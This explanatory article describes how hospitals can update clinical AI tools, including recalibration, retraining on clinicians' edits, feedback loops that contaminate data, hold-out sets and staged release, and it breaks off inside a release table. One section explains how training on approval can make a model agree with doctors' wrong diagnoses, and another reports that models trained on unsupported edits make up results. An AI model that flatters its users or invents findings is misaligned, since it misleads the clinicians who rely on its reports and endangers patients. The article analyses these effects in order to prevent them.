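Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues (2024), in *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology*, redesigned a tool that sorts cells from the nose into nine types. A physician can mark a cell's type as wrong, choose another, or correct the tool's explanation (the cell is purple, not red), and the design adds each correction to the data for retraining. One of the nine physicians who tried it pointed out that an expert may know a cell is not the type the tool chose without knowing what it is. If the form requires the right type, that expert has to guess. Desolda and colleagues suggest a separate class for such cells. In retraining, the correction should lower the probability of the rejected type and leave the other eight alone.

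The physicians rarely corrected the explanations, which some of the more experienced ones considered irrelevant. The researchers had simulated the tool's output and included deliberate errors, so the study tested the interface and cannot show that corrections made the tool more accurate.

### Experts and later results

Expert review takes far more time. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study from researchers with ties to Abridge, nurse practitioners classified edits to hospital summaries. Three reviewers judged each of 25 edits, and the 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, an average of 18 minutes each. The reviewers agreed unanimously on whether an edit was a general improvement or a personal preference in only 16 of the 25 cases.

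The hospital can't do that for every alert. It could send reviewers the cases where clinician and tool disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest, because reviewers would otherwise never see cases where both were wrong in the same way. Two reviewers would judge each case separately and a third would settle any differences. None of them would see the tool's score.

Test results depend less on opinion, but doctors order tests for patients they already suspect have the condition. A patient with sepsis who triggered no alert and had no blood culture may be recorded as not having it. When the tool prompts the tests, its output also contaminates the data later used to update it.

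### A minimum record for each case

For the man on the surgical ward, the record could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Model 3.1, calibration of 1 March, alert threshold 15% |
| Output | 18% at 02:00; 34% at 02:04, after the nurse's entry |
| What the clinicians saw | Nurse: alert, risk and confusion field. Doctor: updated risk and the nurse's entry |
| What they did | Nurse phoned the doctor at 02:05; doctor ordered lactate and started antibiotics |
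| Reason | Patient newly confused since 22:00 |
| Reference diagnosis | Sepsis, agreed by two reviewers five days later |

The version has to include the threshold and calibration as well as the model. The third field matters because a nurse who never opened an alert has not rejected it. Arun and colleagues keep clinical data, AI output and clinicians' overrides separate in their database so that later readers can tell them apart. The hospital also needs records for a sample of patients who triggered no alert, because a file of alerts alone omits the ten patients with sepsis whom the tool missed.

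### New thresholds and recalibrated risks

With such a file, the hospital can choose how much of the tool to change. The smallest change is a new alert threshold, which suits a tool that ranks patients well but raises too many or too few alerts. However, a new threshold doesn't correct the tool's risk estimates.

Recalibration corrects those risks with a formula:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*)

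Here *p* is the tool's original risk and *p*′ is the corrected one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Statisticians estimate *a* and *b* from recent patients whose outcomes they know. If the tool is already well calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so *p*′ equals *p*.

Suppose only 10% of the patients to whom the sepsis tool gives a 20% risk turn out to have sepsis. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4, and a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, so the tool should multiply its odds by 4/9. Keeping *b* at 1 and setting *a* to the natural logarithm of 4/9, about −0.81, multiplies every patient's odds by this factor.

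| | Original risk | Original odds | Odds × 4/9 | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients used for the correction | 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 10% |
| A patient at even odds | 50% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 31% |
| The surgical patient at first | 18% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 9% |
| The surgical patient after the nurse's entry | 34% | 0.52 | 0.23 | 19% |

At 9%, the surgical patient in the third row no longer reaches the 15% threshold, so the nurse gets no alert. To keep the same alerts as before, the hospital must lower the threshold to about 7%. Anyone who recalibrates a tool has to decide on the threshold again.

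Data from one group of patients can't show whether the same factor suits everyone, so the formula also has *b*. A *b* below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.5, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. As *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains, recalibration leaves patients in the same order. It therefore can't correct the order when a tool ranks the wrong patients first.

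The main advantage of recalibration is that it needs little data. The COVID-19 survival models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* check their predictions against the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones, and update when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeds three percentage points. All the updating methods the researchers tried on their main model narrowed that gap by about ten percentage points. They chose recalibration because it needed fewer patients, and adjusting *a* alone did almost as well. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang also found that adjusting *a* was more reliable than refitting the whole score when they had few recent outcomes. They recommend the simplest update that fixes the problem.

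Hospitals may need such corrections more often than they realise. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of them during development.

### Instructions and stored notes

A language model that writes out possible diagnoses gives no single probability to recalibrate. The hospital can instead change the model's standing instructions, for example by telling it to ask about new confusion in anyone who had surgery in the past week. Clinicians can read, debate and delete such an instruction. But nobody can calculate its effects in advance, as they can with the 4/9 adjustment, and an instruction written for surgical patients may change the model's answers about other patients.

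Stored notes from past cases are more specific and harder to manage. A note that a confused patient with a normal temperature had sepsis may help with the next similar patient. It may also lead the tool to give one memorable case more weight than many ordinary ones, and notes from different doctors will eventually conflict. The hospital could record each note's author, set an expiry date, and remove anything that identifies the patient.

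### Clinicians reviewing a model round by round

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that uses clinicians' comments to build prediction models from past records. An AI agent reads clinical notes and proposes risk factors as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a normal gait. It answers the questions for every patient and keeps the few that best predict the outcome. Clinicians and data scientists then review the factors, their weights and the patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. They change the agent's instructions, the data or the code, and the agent starts again.

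One model predicts which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a child with a brain injury above one without, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" was a risk factor, but doctors usually learn of a bleed only from the scan; another factor reflected how doctors write notes | Removed children who already had scan results; required questions about the patient |
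| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score on a coma scale raised the risk | Required each factor to point in the medically expected direction |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUCs were now 0.93 and 0.80 | Stopped |

The most valuable correction lowered the model's AUC. Many children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis, and the first model's output partly repeated that diagnosis. An automatic process that accepted only changes that raised the AUC would have left this error in place.

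In the second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the first round considered only the patient's characteristics. After the clinician pointed out that the type of operation often matters more, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. A third round, with more precise questions and medications added, raised the AUC to 0.73. On patients from a later period, however, the three rounds scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the last gain did not carry over. More precise questions may still be useful if they lead two clinicians to give the same answer.

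Each round of review took the teams one to two hours, and ICT&health's *AI and clinicians team up to build better prediction tools* (2026) puts the combined effort at under eight hours, which seems to leave out the programming between meetings. The head-injury model did far better than the standard PECARN rule (AUC 0.75), but a one-off list of risk factors, with no rounds of review, reached 0.88. The repeated feedback therefore added less to the AUC than the comparison with PECARN suggests. All the data were old records from one medical centre, and nobody has yet tested the models on patients as they arrive.

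HACHI does not update a tool already in use, but the sepsis group could review a retrained model in the same way if its maker can list what the model relies on. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), a later reflection on the project, reports that the clinicians' feedback went well beyond the developers' expectations. It does not settle how often a team should ask clinicians for feedback.

### Retraining on clinicians' edits

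Retraining can correct errors that recalibration cannot, such as ranking confused surgical patients too low. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites evidence that retraining on the full history is more robust than incremental updates on recent data alone, although old records may describe care the hospital no longer gives.

Improving a model may disadvantage patients with less data. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates that added new kinds of data to models for emergency patients. The update that improved prediction pushed patients without the new data down the alert lists, even though the stated risks became better calibrated. If the sepsis tool's maker adds confusion as an input to the model, patients whose nurses had no time to record it could also move down the list. This is worth checking before release.

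Clinicians' edits to notes are difficult to train on because clinicians know things the model was never given. A doctor who adds a laboratory result to a draft improves the note, but a model trained to produce that note from the original input, which lacked the result, learns to make up results. Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 consultations from a deployed AI scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input did not support.

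Because real edits of this kind are not public, they tested the consequences on simulated ones. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. A larger model, GPT-5.5, revised each draft to match the summary that a clinician had written at the time, and the researchers trained the small models on the revisions. The new summaries covered more of what clinicians would include, but their accuracy against the patient's earlier notes fell, on a scale from 1 to 5:

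| Model | Before training | After training on all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Llama | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| Qwen | 3.39 | 1.94 |

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 find the unsupported additions and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten stays. For eight stays, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model for nine of the ten.

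Ten stays is a small sample, and simulated edits may be tidier than real ones. The filter also makes mistakes. On the Gemma drafts, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether the record supported an edit. Still, the danger comes from how such training works and does not depend on the exact figures. The discarded edits can also help identify information the scribe lacks. If doctors keep adding laboratory results, it probably needs access to the laboratory system, which retraining cannot provide.

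### Why training on approval teaches agreement

Makers of language models often train them on people's preferences. In one common method, they train a second model to predict which answers people will approve, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly. This method does not check whether a diagnosis is right.

Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases. They approve 90% of answers that match their own diagnosis and 40% of answers that don't. One model repeats the doctor's diagnosis. Another works independently and is right in 80 cases, and it agrees with the doctor in 60 of those 80.

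| Out of 100 cases | Repeats the doctor | Works independently |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 70 | 80 |
| Agrees with the doctor | 100 | 60 |
| Doctor approves | 90 | 70 |

The independent model is more accurate but earns 20 fewer approvals, so training on approval favours the model that repeats the doctor's opinion. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the doctors are sincere. Acceptance rates and counts of unedited notes have the same flaw. The effect can arise even if the model never receives the doctor's opinion, because it can learn which diagnoses are popular on the ward.

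This is one plausible source of the content steering that Lopez and colleagues measured, although their experiments do not identify its cause. The hospital can reduce the risk by scoring diagnoses only against the reference diagnosis and using ratings for presentation, such as length and layout. It can also run the three-version steering test before and after training to check whether the training has made the model more likely to follow clinicians' wrong opinions.

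### Updating after every patient

An adaptive tool can update itself as each outcome arrives. Before HACHI, Jean Feng worked on a cautious version of this with a team that included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and keep adjusting *a* and *b* in the recalibration formula.

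The method starts with values of *a* and *b* that suit the original model and specifies how uncertain they are. When a patient's outcome becomes known, the method uses Bayes' theorem to shift both values slightly towards ones that would have predicted it better. One surprising outcome hardly changes them, but a long run of patients with lower risk than predicted will change them more.

This method is attractive because it guarantees that the updated tool won't do much worse than the locked one. Each prediction receives a penalty, which is larger when a confident prediction turns out wrong. After *T* patients, the updated tool's average penalty can exceed the locked tool's by at most an amount roughly proportional to (*d*/*T*) · log(1 + *T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of values being adjusted. With two values, this limit is about a sixth as large after 1,000 patients as after 100. The guarantee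 holds for any sequence of patients and however poor the original model is. It weakens as *d* grows, so it is of little use for a model with thousands of parameters.

The researchers replayed 108,002 past admissions to UCSF with a model for chronic lung disease. Recalibration reduced an index of calibration error, for which zero is perfect, from 1.53 to 0.69. A variant that lets the best values of *a* and *b* change over time reduced it to 0.45. The AUC stayed close to 0.904, as expected from recalibration, but rose to about 0.925 when the method also blended in a second, periodically refitted model.

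Because the guarantee is about average performance, the tool can still perform badly in some weeks or for some groups of patients. In a simulation with two groups, the variant had an error of 0.59 in the smaller group, which made up a fifth of the patients, and 0.18 in the larger. Adjusting for group membership lowered the smaller group's error to 0.50 but raised the larger group's to 0.23. The method also depends on the recorded outcomes being correct. Feng and her co-authors suggest waiting before using them, to allow time for missed diagnoses to be discovered.

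Later studies support regular updating more clearly than continuous updating. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating at intervals worked better than updating once. Bayesian updating did best in simulations with new predictors and less data, but no method was best on real data with a rare outcome. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises work by Davis and colleagues, who updated a kidney-injury model only when monitoring showed a need. One retraining and two recalibrations in six years gave good results, while the original model came to overstate the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that frequent updates can introduce new biases and that guidance is scarce.

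The sepsis team settles its diagnoses days later and sees about 50 cases per 1,000 admissions, so a quarterly recalibration that someone checks would probably give it most of the benefit of continuous updating. Continuous updating makes more sense where outcomes are numerous, undisputed and known quickly.

### One shared model or many versions

A shared model learns from more patients, including rare cases that one hospital might see once a year, and its maker has only one version to test, but it may not fit any one hospital well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital, built at one hospital, that performed better at others after it was retrained on each one's data. Separate versions are not always necessary. In HACHI's single head-injury model, giving the smaller campus equal weight raised the AUC there from 0.71 to 0.80.

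A sensible compromise is for hospitals to share the model but each set its own threshold and *a*, and also *b* if it has enough data. Fifty patients with sepsis are enough for a rough estimate of *a*, but far too few to retrain a large model. A separate version for each nurse would have even less data, perhaps a dozen septic patients a year.

Note-writing tools are different, because much of what clinicians change is style. Guo and colleagues recommend templates for each specialty and controlled learning from a clinician's earlier edits. The specialty may be the better place to start, because in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words and family doctors 8%. It is also difficult for software to separate personal taste from general improvement. The filter that Jeong and colleagues built matched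 the experts in only 13 of 25 edits.

Versions of a tool personalized for individual clinicians should differ only in style. A diagnostic model tuned to one doctor's past opinions would please that doctor but gradually develop the same blind spots, and eventually miss diagnoses in the same patients.

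## Detecting when the tool is learning from its own influence

Every update to a tool relies on records of past patients, and using the tool changes what those records contain. An alert can prompt a blood culture that nobody would otherwise have taken, or lead a doctor to write "sepsis" in the notes. If the tool's maker trains the next version on these records, the model learns partly from its own earlier output. Records whose labels or outcomes the tool has influenced are called contaminated data.

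Contamination can arise in four ways, and each leaves a sign in the hospital's figures.

| What happens | Effect on the records | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept wrong flags and record the disease | Healthy patients appear ill | Precision rises after launch although the model is the same |
| Nobody checks the patients without a flag | Ill patients appear healthy | Almost no recorded cases without a flag, so sensitivity looks close to 100% |
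| A correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the outcome | High-risk patients appear low-risk | Fewer events than predicted after alerts, then fewer alerts after retraining |
| A gloomy prediction leads clinicians to withhold treatment | Patients who could have lived appear hopeless | More deaths than predicted among patients with the worst scores |

These signs justify a closer look but don't prove contamination, because drift can also produce any of them. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, practice or the tool have changed.

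### Wrong flags and unchecked patients

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients and flags 200, of whom 100 are ill. Clinicians accept 90% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones, so they record 130 patients as ill. The tool misses another 30 ill patients. Nobody tests them, and the record lists them as healthy.

| | In reality | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ill | 100 | 130 |
| Flagged and healthy | 100 | 70 |
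| Not flagged and ill | 30 | 0 |
| Not flagged and healthy | 770 | 800 |
| Precision | 50% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 100% |

The record makes the tool look better than it is on both measures. The total number of cases doesn't reveal the problem either, because the record correctly puts it at 130. But 40 of the patients recorded as ill are healthy, and 40 ill patients are missing: the 30 whom nobody tested and ten whose correct flags the clinicians rejected.

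A model trained on this record would learn to flag more patients like the 40 healthy ones and to give low scores to patients like the 30 it missed. Clinicians are then less likely to test patients with low scores, so the next record lacks the cases that could correct the error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a whole group of people disappears from the training data.

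Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, propose a simple test for such loops. The hospital compares the share of recorded cases that the tool flagged before and after launch and checks whether any rise is larger than chance would explain. In the example, the share would rise from 77% to 100%. Shadow mode can supply the earlier figure, provided the diagnoses from that period are sound.

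The same researchers simulated repeated updates on 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever their model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's outcome to death before the next update. This represented a doctor who believes the prediction and switches to palliative care, but a mistakenly recorded diagnosis would affect training in the same way.

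The researchers began with a model that flagged 20% of survivors. This false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates, even though they reset the threshold each time to hold it at 20% on the available data. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

Retraining on only the latest year's records, a standard way to help a model keep up with changing patients, was among the worst methods in the simulation because it left out the older, cleaner records that would have diluted the wrong labels. In another comparison, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one updated every year with contaminated records. Yearly updating was better when the records were clean.

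*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines what developers can do about this problem. It mostly assumes the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. The threshold with the best initial balance of precision and sensitivity wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold with a slightly worse initial balance flagged 9%, and the model performed better over the following years. When there were many false alarms, more complex models deteriorated faster because they fitted the wrong labels more closely.

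Scepticism from the simulated clinicians also helped. A model with a 20% false positive rate did better over time when clinicians caught half the false alarms than when a stricter threshold removed half of them. The stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, while the clinicians caught errors at random, including ones the model was confident about. Real clinicians probably catch the implausible alarms and miss the plausible ones, which would reduce the benefit, and automation bias would reduce it further.

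### Warnings that prevent the outcome

A tool can also contaminate its records by working well. Suppose the fictional hospital adds a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. In one group of patients, 40% will go into shock without early treatment and 20% will with it. The model alerts doctors when the predicted risk is at least 30%, and they give the early treatment only after an alert.

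| Version | Learned from | Stated risk | Alert? | Patients who go into shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients before the tool | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | Patients treated after version 1's alerts | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | Patients for whom version 2 raised no alert | 40% | Yes | 20% |

While version 2 is in use, 20 more patients in every 100 go into shock. Yet it would pass an ordinary accuracy test before release, because it predicts a 20% risk and 20% of the patients in its data went into shock. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* acknowledges this problem. The study had to assume that successful prevention biased its data very little, and it notes that neither internal nor external validation could check this.

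Both figures are correct: 40% is the risk without the extra treatment, and 20% is the risk with it. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the first figure, but the new records show the second. A tool that detects whether a patient already has sepsis is less affected by this problem, because treatment does not change whether the patient had sepsis. The hospital can therefore reduce contamination by choosing an outcome that treatment cannot change, if such an outcome is clinically useful.

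In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley and colleagues (2021) studied repeated updates that ignore the tool's influence. The scores may alternate between two values, as in the table, or settle at a value that already includes the tool's effect. They also showed that fitting the model better can lead to worse results. In the shock example, a cruder update that lowered the stated risk only to 32% would have kept the alerts on.

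Performative prediction is the general theory of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes retraining as a repeated step:

*θ*ₖ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss(*z*; *θ*) over data *z* from *D*(*θ*ₖ)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the loss measures its prediction errors, and *D*(*θ*ₖ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from using version *k*. A model is performatively stable if this retraining step returns the same model. It is then the best fit to the data that its own use produces, but another model might still lead to better results.

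Retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, according to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Here *ε* is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *γ* is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* is how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak and gradual.

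The shock example can be changed to meet that requirement. Suppose that, instead of using an alert threshold, doctors treat a share of the group equal to twice the stated risk. At a stated risk of 40%, they treat 80% of patients, and 24% of the group go into shock. Successive retrainings then give stated risks of 24%, 30%, 28% and 29%, and settle at about 29%. The tool is now stable and perfectly calibrated, but patients were better off with the first version, because doctors now treat only 57% of the group and 29% go into shock. The scores alternated in the original example because, with a threshold, a small change in the score can switch treatment on or off for everyone.

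*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. If part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, suitably constrained retraining converges to the direction of that stable part, however strong the model's influence. A patient's underlying illness could be such a signal. However, finding the right direction may preserve the ranking of patients without giving the right level of risk, which an alert threshold of 30% depends on.

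*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known simulation with hospital data. It used records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. For one task, predicting death after admission to intensive care, the researchers divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. Their lowest assumption was that acting on the model's predictions saved 5% of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted, and they changed those patients' outcomes in the records to survival.

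After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and specificity at a threshold set for 90% sensitivity fell from 44% to 27%. This drop in specificity is probably larger than usual, because results fluctuated widely between periods. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 60% to 48%. To represent neglect of unflagged patients, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly left unflagged, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. Retrained models tended to understate risk, as in the shock example.

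Vaid and colleagues also found that one tool can distort the data used to train another. They simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death on the resulting records. Preventing the injury had also prevented some deaths. When doctors prevented half of the injuries the first model correctly predicted, the second model's specificity was 54%, compared with 63% on records unaffected by the first model. A hospital that trains a mortality model on records from its surgical wards therefore needs to know whether the sepsis tool was in use there.

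### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A self-fulfilling prediction can harm patients and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy near the end of life. To spare patients the side effects of treatment that will not help, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

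With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the effect could look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| The model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Whether a rising AUC is good or bad depends on what doctors did before. If they used to treat nobody and now successfully treat high-risk patients, the AUC falls, and a hospital might withdraw a useful tool.

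Calibration is more informative in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But routine recalibration would lower the prediction to 20% and remove the warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a model restricts ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A stem-cell transplant recipient with a predicted chance of 9% would be refused. Such patients die without ECMO, so after retraining the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the records will never show that it could save these patients, because they never receive it.

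Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes it did not affect. The proof assumes a simple setting in which nothing else changes. Still, a hospital that sees perfect calibration after launch has reason to check whether anyone is acting on the tool. If calibration has worsened, fewer bad outcomes than predicted could mean that some were prevented, while more could mean harm.

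### Evidence from tools in use

No published study appears to have documented any of these loops in a clinical AI tool in routine use. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that researchers had seen such loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare, and the direct evidence has hardly improved since. In their simulations, Adam, Vaid and their colleagues used real patients' records but chose how strongly the model influenced the outcomes.

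In the closest medical case, a model learned from doctors' influence rather than its own. The model predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned to associate asthma with lower risk, apparently because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper cites an analysis of the property website Zillow, whose overestimates of house prices pushed those prices up. The mechanism is therefore real, but the size of its effect in hospitals is unknown.

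The lack of documented cases of tools learning from their own influence is weak reassurance, because records a tool has influenced can make it look accurate, and hospitals often don't record which actions followed its output. Studies that replay old records can't show whether this is happening either. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. That is good evidence for retraining when patients and practice change, but the simulated model had no influence on who was admitted.

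### Remedies and what they cost

Logging every output and action is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it. The minimum record for each case already contains most of the necessary information, but the hospital should add the time treatment started, since an alert cannot have prompted antibiotics given before it. The log shows which patients the tool may have influenced, but not what would have happened to them without it. Vaid and colleagues recovered only part of the lost performance when they gave the model information on which patients had received care prompted by a prediction, or left those patients out.

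Leaving out patients can also remove too much data. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, discarding every new patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels. This worked because hospitals record deaths whether or not a tool has predicted them. In the example of 1,000 patients, the same remedy would discard all 130 recorded cases.

Testing a random sample of unflagged patients lets the hospital estimate how many cases the tool misses. If it tests 80 of the 800, it should expect to find three ill patients, which suggests about 30 missed cases in total. Three is too few for a precise estimate, and the true number missed could be anywhere from about 6 to 85, with sensitivity between 54% and 94%. Testing 400 would narrow the range for sensitivity to about 67% to 85%, but nearly all of those tests would be negative.

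Independent reviewers can correct the diagnoses of flagged patients. For the 200 in the example, two reviewers spending 15 minutes each on every patient would need 100 hours in total. Even if the score is hidden, the notes may reveal the alert with entries such as "sepsis alert, antibiotics started". Reviewers could therefore work first from the vital signs, test results and notes from before the alert, then from later results with references to the tool removed. They would still see the tests that the tool had prompted.

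Even a modest share of independent labels can help limit how far bias grows when a model learns from its own output. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of image and language models, derives upper limits on that growth. If each retraining adds at most a small bias *δ*, the total stays below *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of new examples that people label and *k* the number that the model labels. The limit is ten times *δ* if people label one new example in ten, and twice *δ* if they label half. Clinical records may not meet the study's conditions, but the formula shows why each update needs new independent labels.

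Developers can also model treatment effects, so that the tool estimates a patient's risk both with and without treatment. The shock model would then report separate risks of 40% without treatment and 20% with it. This requires complete records of who received treatment and why. If doctors treat the patients who look sickest, and the records do not capture how sick they looked, treatment will seem less effective than it is. If doctors treat everyone above the threshold, the records include no untreated patients in that group, so the estimate of their risk without treatment depends on assumptions.

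Withholding the tool's output for a few randomly chosen patients avoids most of these assumptions. The software calculates and stores their scores but shows them to nobody, and clinicians treat these patients as they would without the tool. The maker then updates the model using only data from this hold-out set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) explains that patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors left them untreated for a reason, often a low score.

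A larger hold-out set makes the update more accurate but denies more patients the tool's help. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a hold-out set of the best size, the total harm from inaccurate updates and withheld help grows in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would mean four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. This favours one hold-out set shared by many hospitals over a separate one in each.

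Random withholding can also show whether the tool influences outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many patients such a comparison needs when predictions are random. Their method assigns a positive or negative prediction by chance, which no hospital should do with sick patients, but their formula also works for comparing patients whose scores are shown with those whose scores are hidden:

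*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

Here *N* is the number of patients in each group, *s* is the sum of the two event rates and *d* is their difference. *N* is about 40 for rates of 40% and 20%, and about 4,600 for rates of 40% and 38%. At these sizes the test would detect the difference only about half the time, so a hospital that wants the usual 80% chance needs roughly twice as many patients. If it finds no influence in a few hundred patients, the influence may be too small to detect with that number. The formula also assumes the same effect in everyone, so harm to some patients could cancel out benefit to others.

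### When withholding the output is ethical

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set, a group of patients treated without the tool, because errors in a badly updated tool affect everyone. But the patients in that group bear the harm of going without the tool, while later patients get most of the benefit. The need for clean data and the harm from withholding the tool also tend to grow together, because a tool that prevents more deaths also contaminates its records more.

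*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing patients for the hold-out set. A simple random sample represents the population best, but a doctor may have to treat one patient without a score when the patient in the next bed has one. Choosing whole wards or hospitals at random avoids this but makes care depend on where patients are treated. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated tool may serve some groups badly.

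Consent is a difficulty for the random methods. In the UK, doctors don't need consent to use a prediction model, but Chislett and colleagues think doctors may need it to deliberately withhold the model's output, because doing so is not necessarily in the patient's interest. The researchers also doubt that a hold-out set is acceptable, even with volunteers, if patients are likely to come to direct harm without the tool.

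Withholding is therefore easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the tool helps. The fictional hospital could introduce its sepsis tool on one ward after another in random order, running it in shadow mode on the wards still waiting. Those wards would supply records that the tool had not influenced, and their patients would receive their usual care. The hospital could also compare patients' outcomes between wards with and without the tool, which comes close to the cluster-randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of safety.

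Once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives, hiding them at random is much harder to justify. If the hospital hid them for 5% of 20,000 admissions, this would affect 1,000 patients, including about 50 with sepsis, 40 of whom the tool would have flagged. Nurses and doctors would recognise many of the 40 anyway, but some would get antibiotics later than they could have. The hospital could instead hide only alerts just above the threshold, say for predicted risks between 15% and 20%, where the benefit is least certain, and always show alerts for higher risks. It would then learn nothing new about the sickest patients from hiding alerts, and would have to rely on blind review and treatment-effect models for them.

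## Testing, releasing and monitoring each new version

Retraining a tool on clean records can improve it, but does not always do so. Suppose the maker of the fictional hospital's sepsis tool retrains model 3.1 on reviewed cases from several hospitals and offers model 3.2, which gives more weight to confusion and pulse. The hospital must decide whether to install 3.2, how to introduce it, and when to go back to 3.1.

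### Six steps from candidate to release

The signatories and limits below are examples. The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results, because a disappointing figure is easy to excuse afterwards. Li and colleagues similarly recommend a staged rollout with guardrails that the hospital registers in advance. If the US regulator has approved a predetermined change control plan for the tool, that plan may already set some of the limits.

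| Step | Who signs | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the candidate: model, inputs, calibration and alert threshold | The maker's release manager | Any later change, which sends the candidate back to this step |
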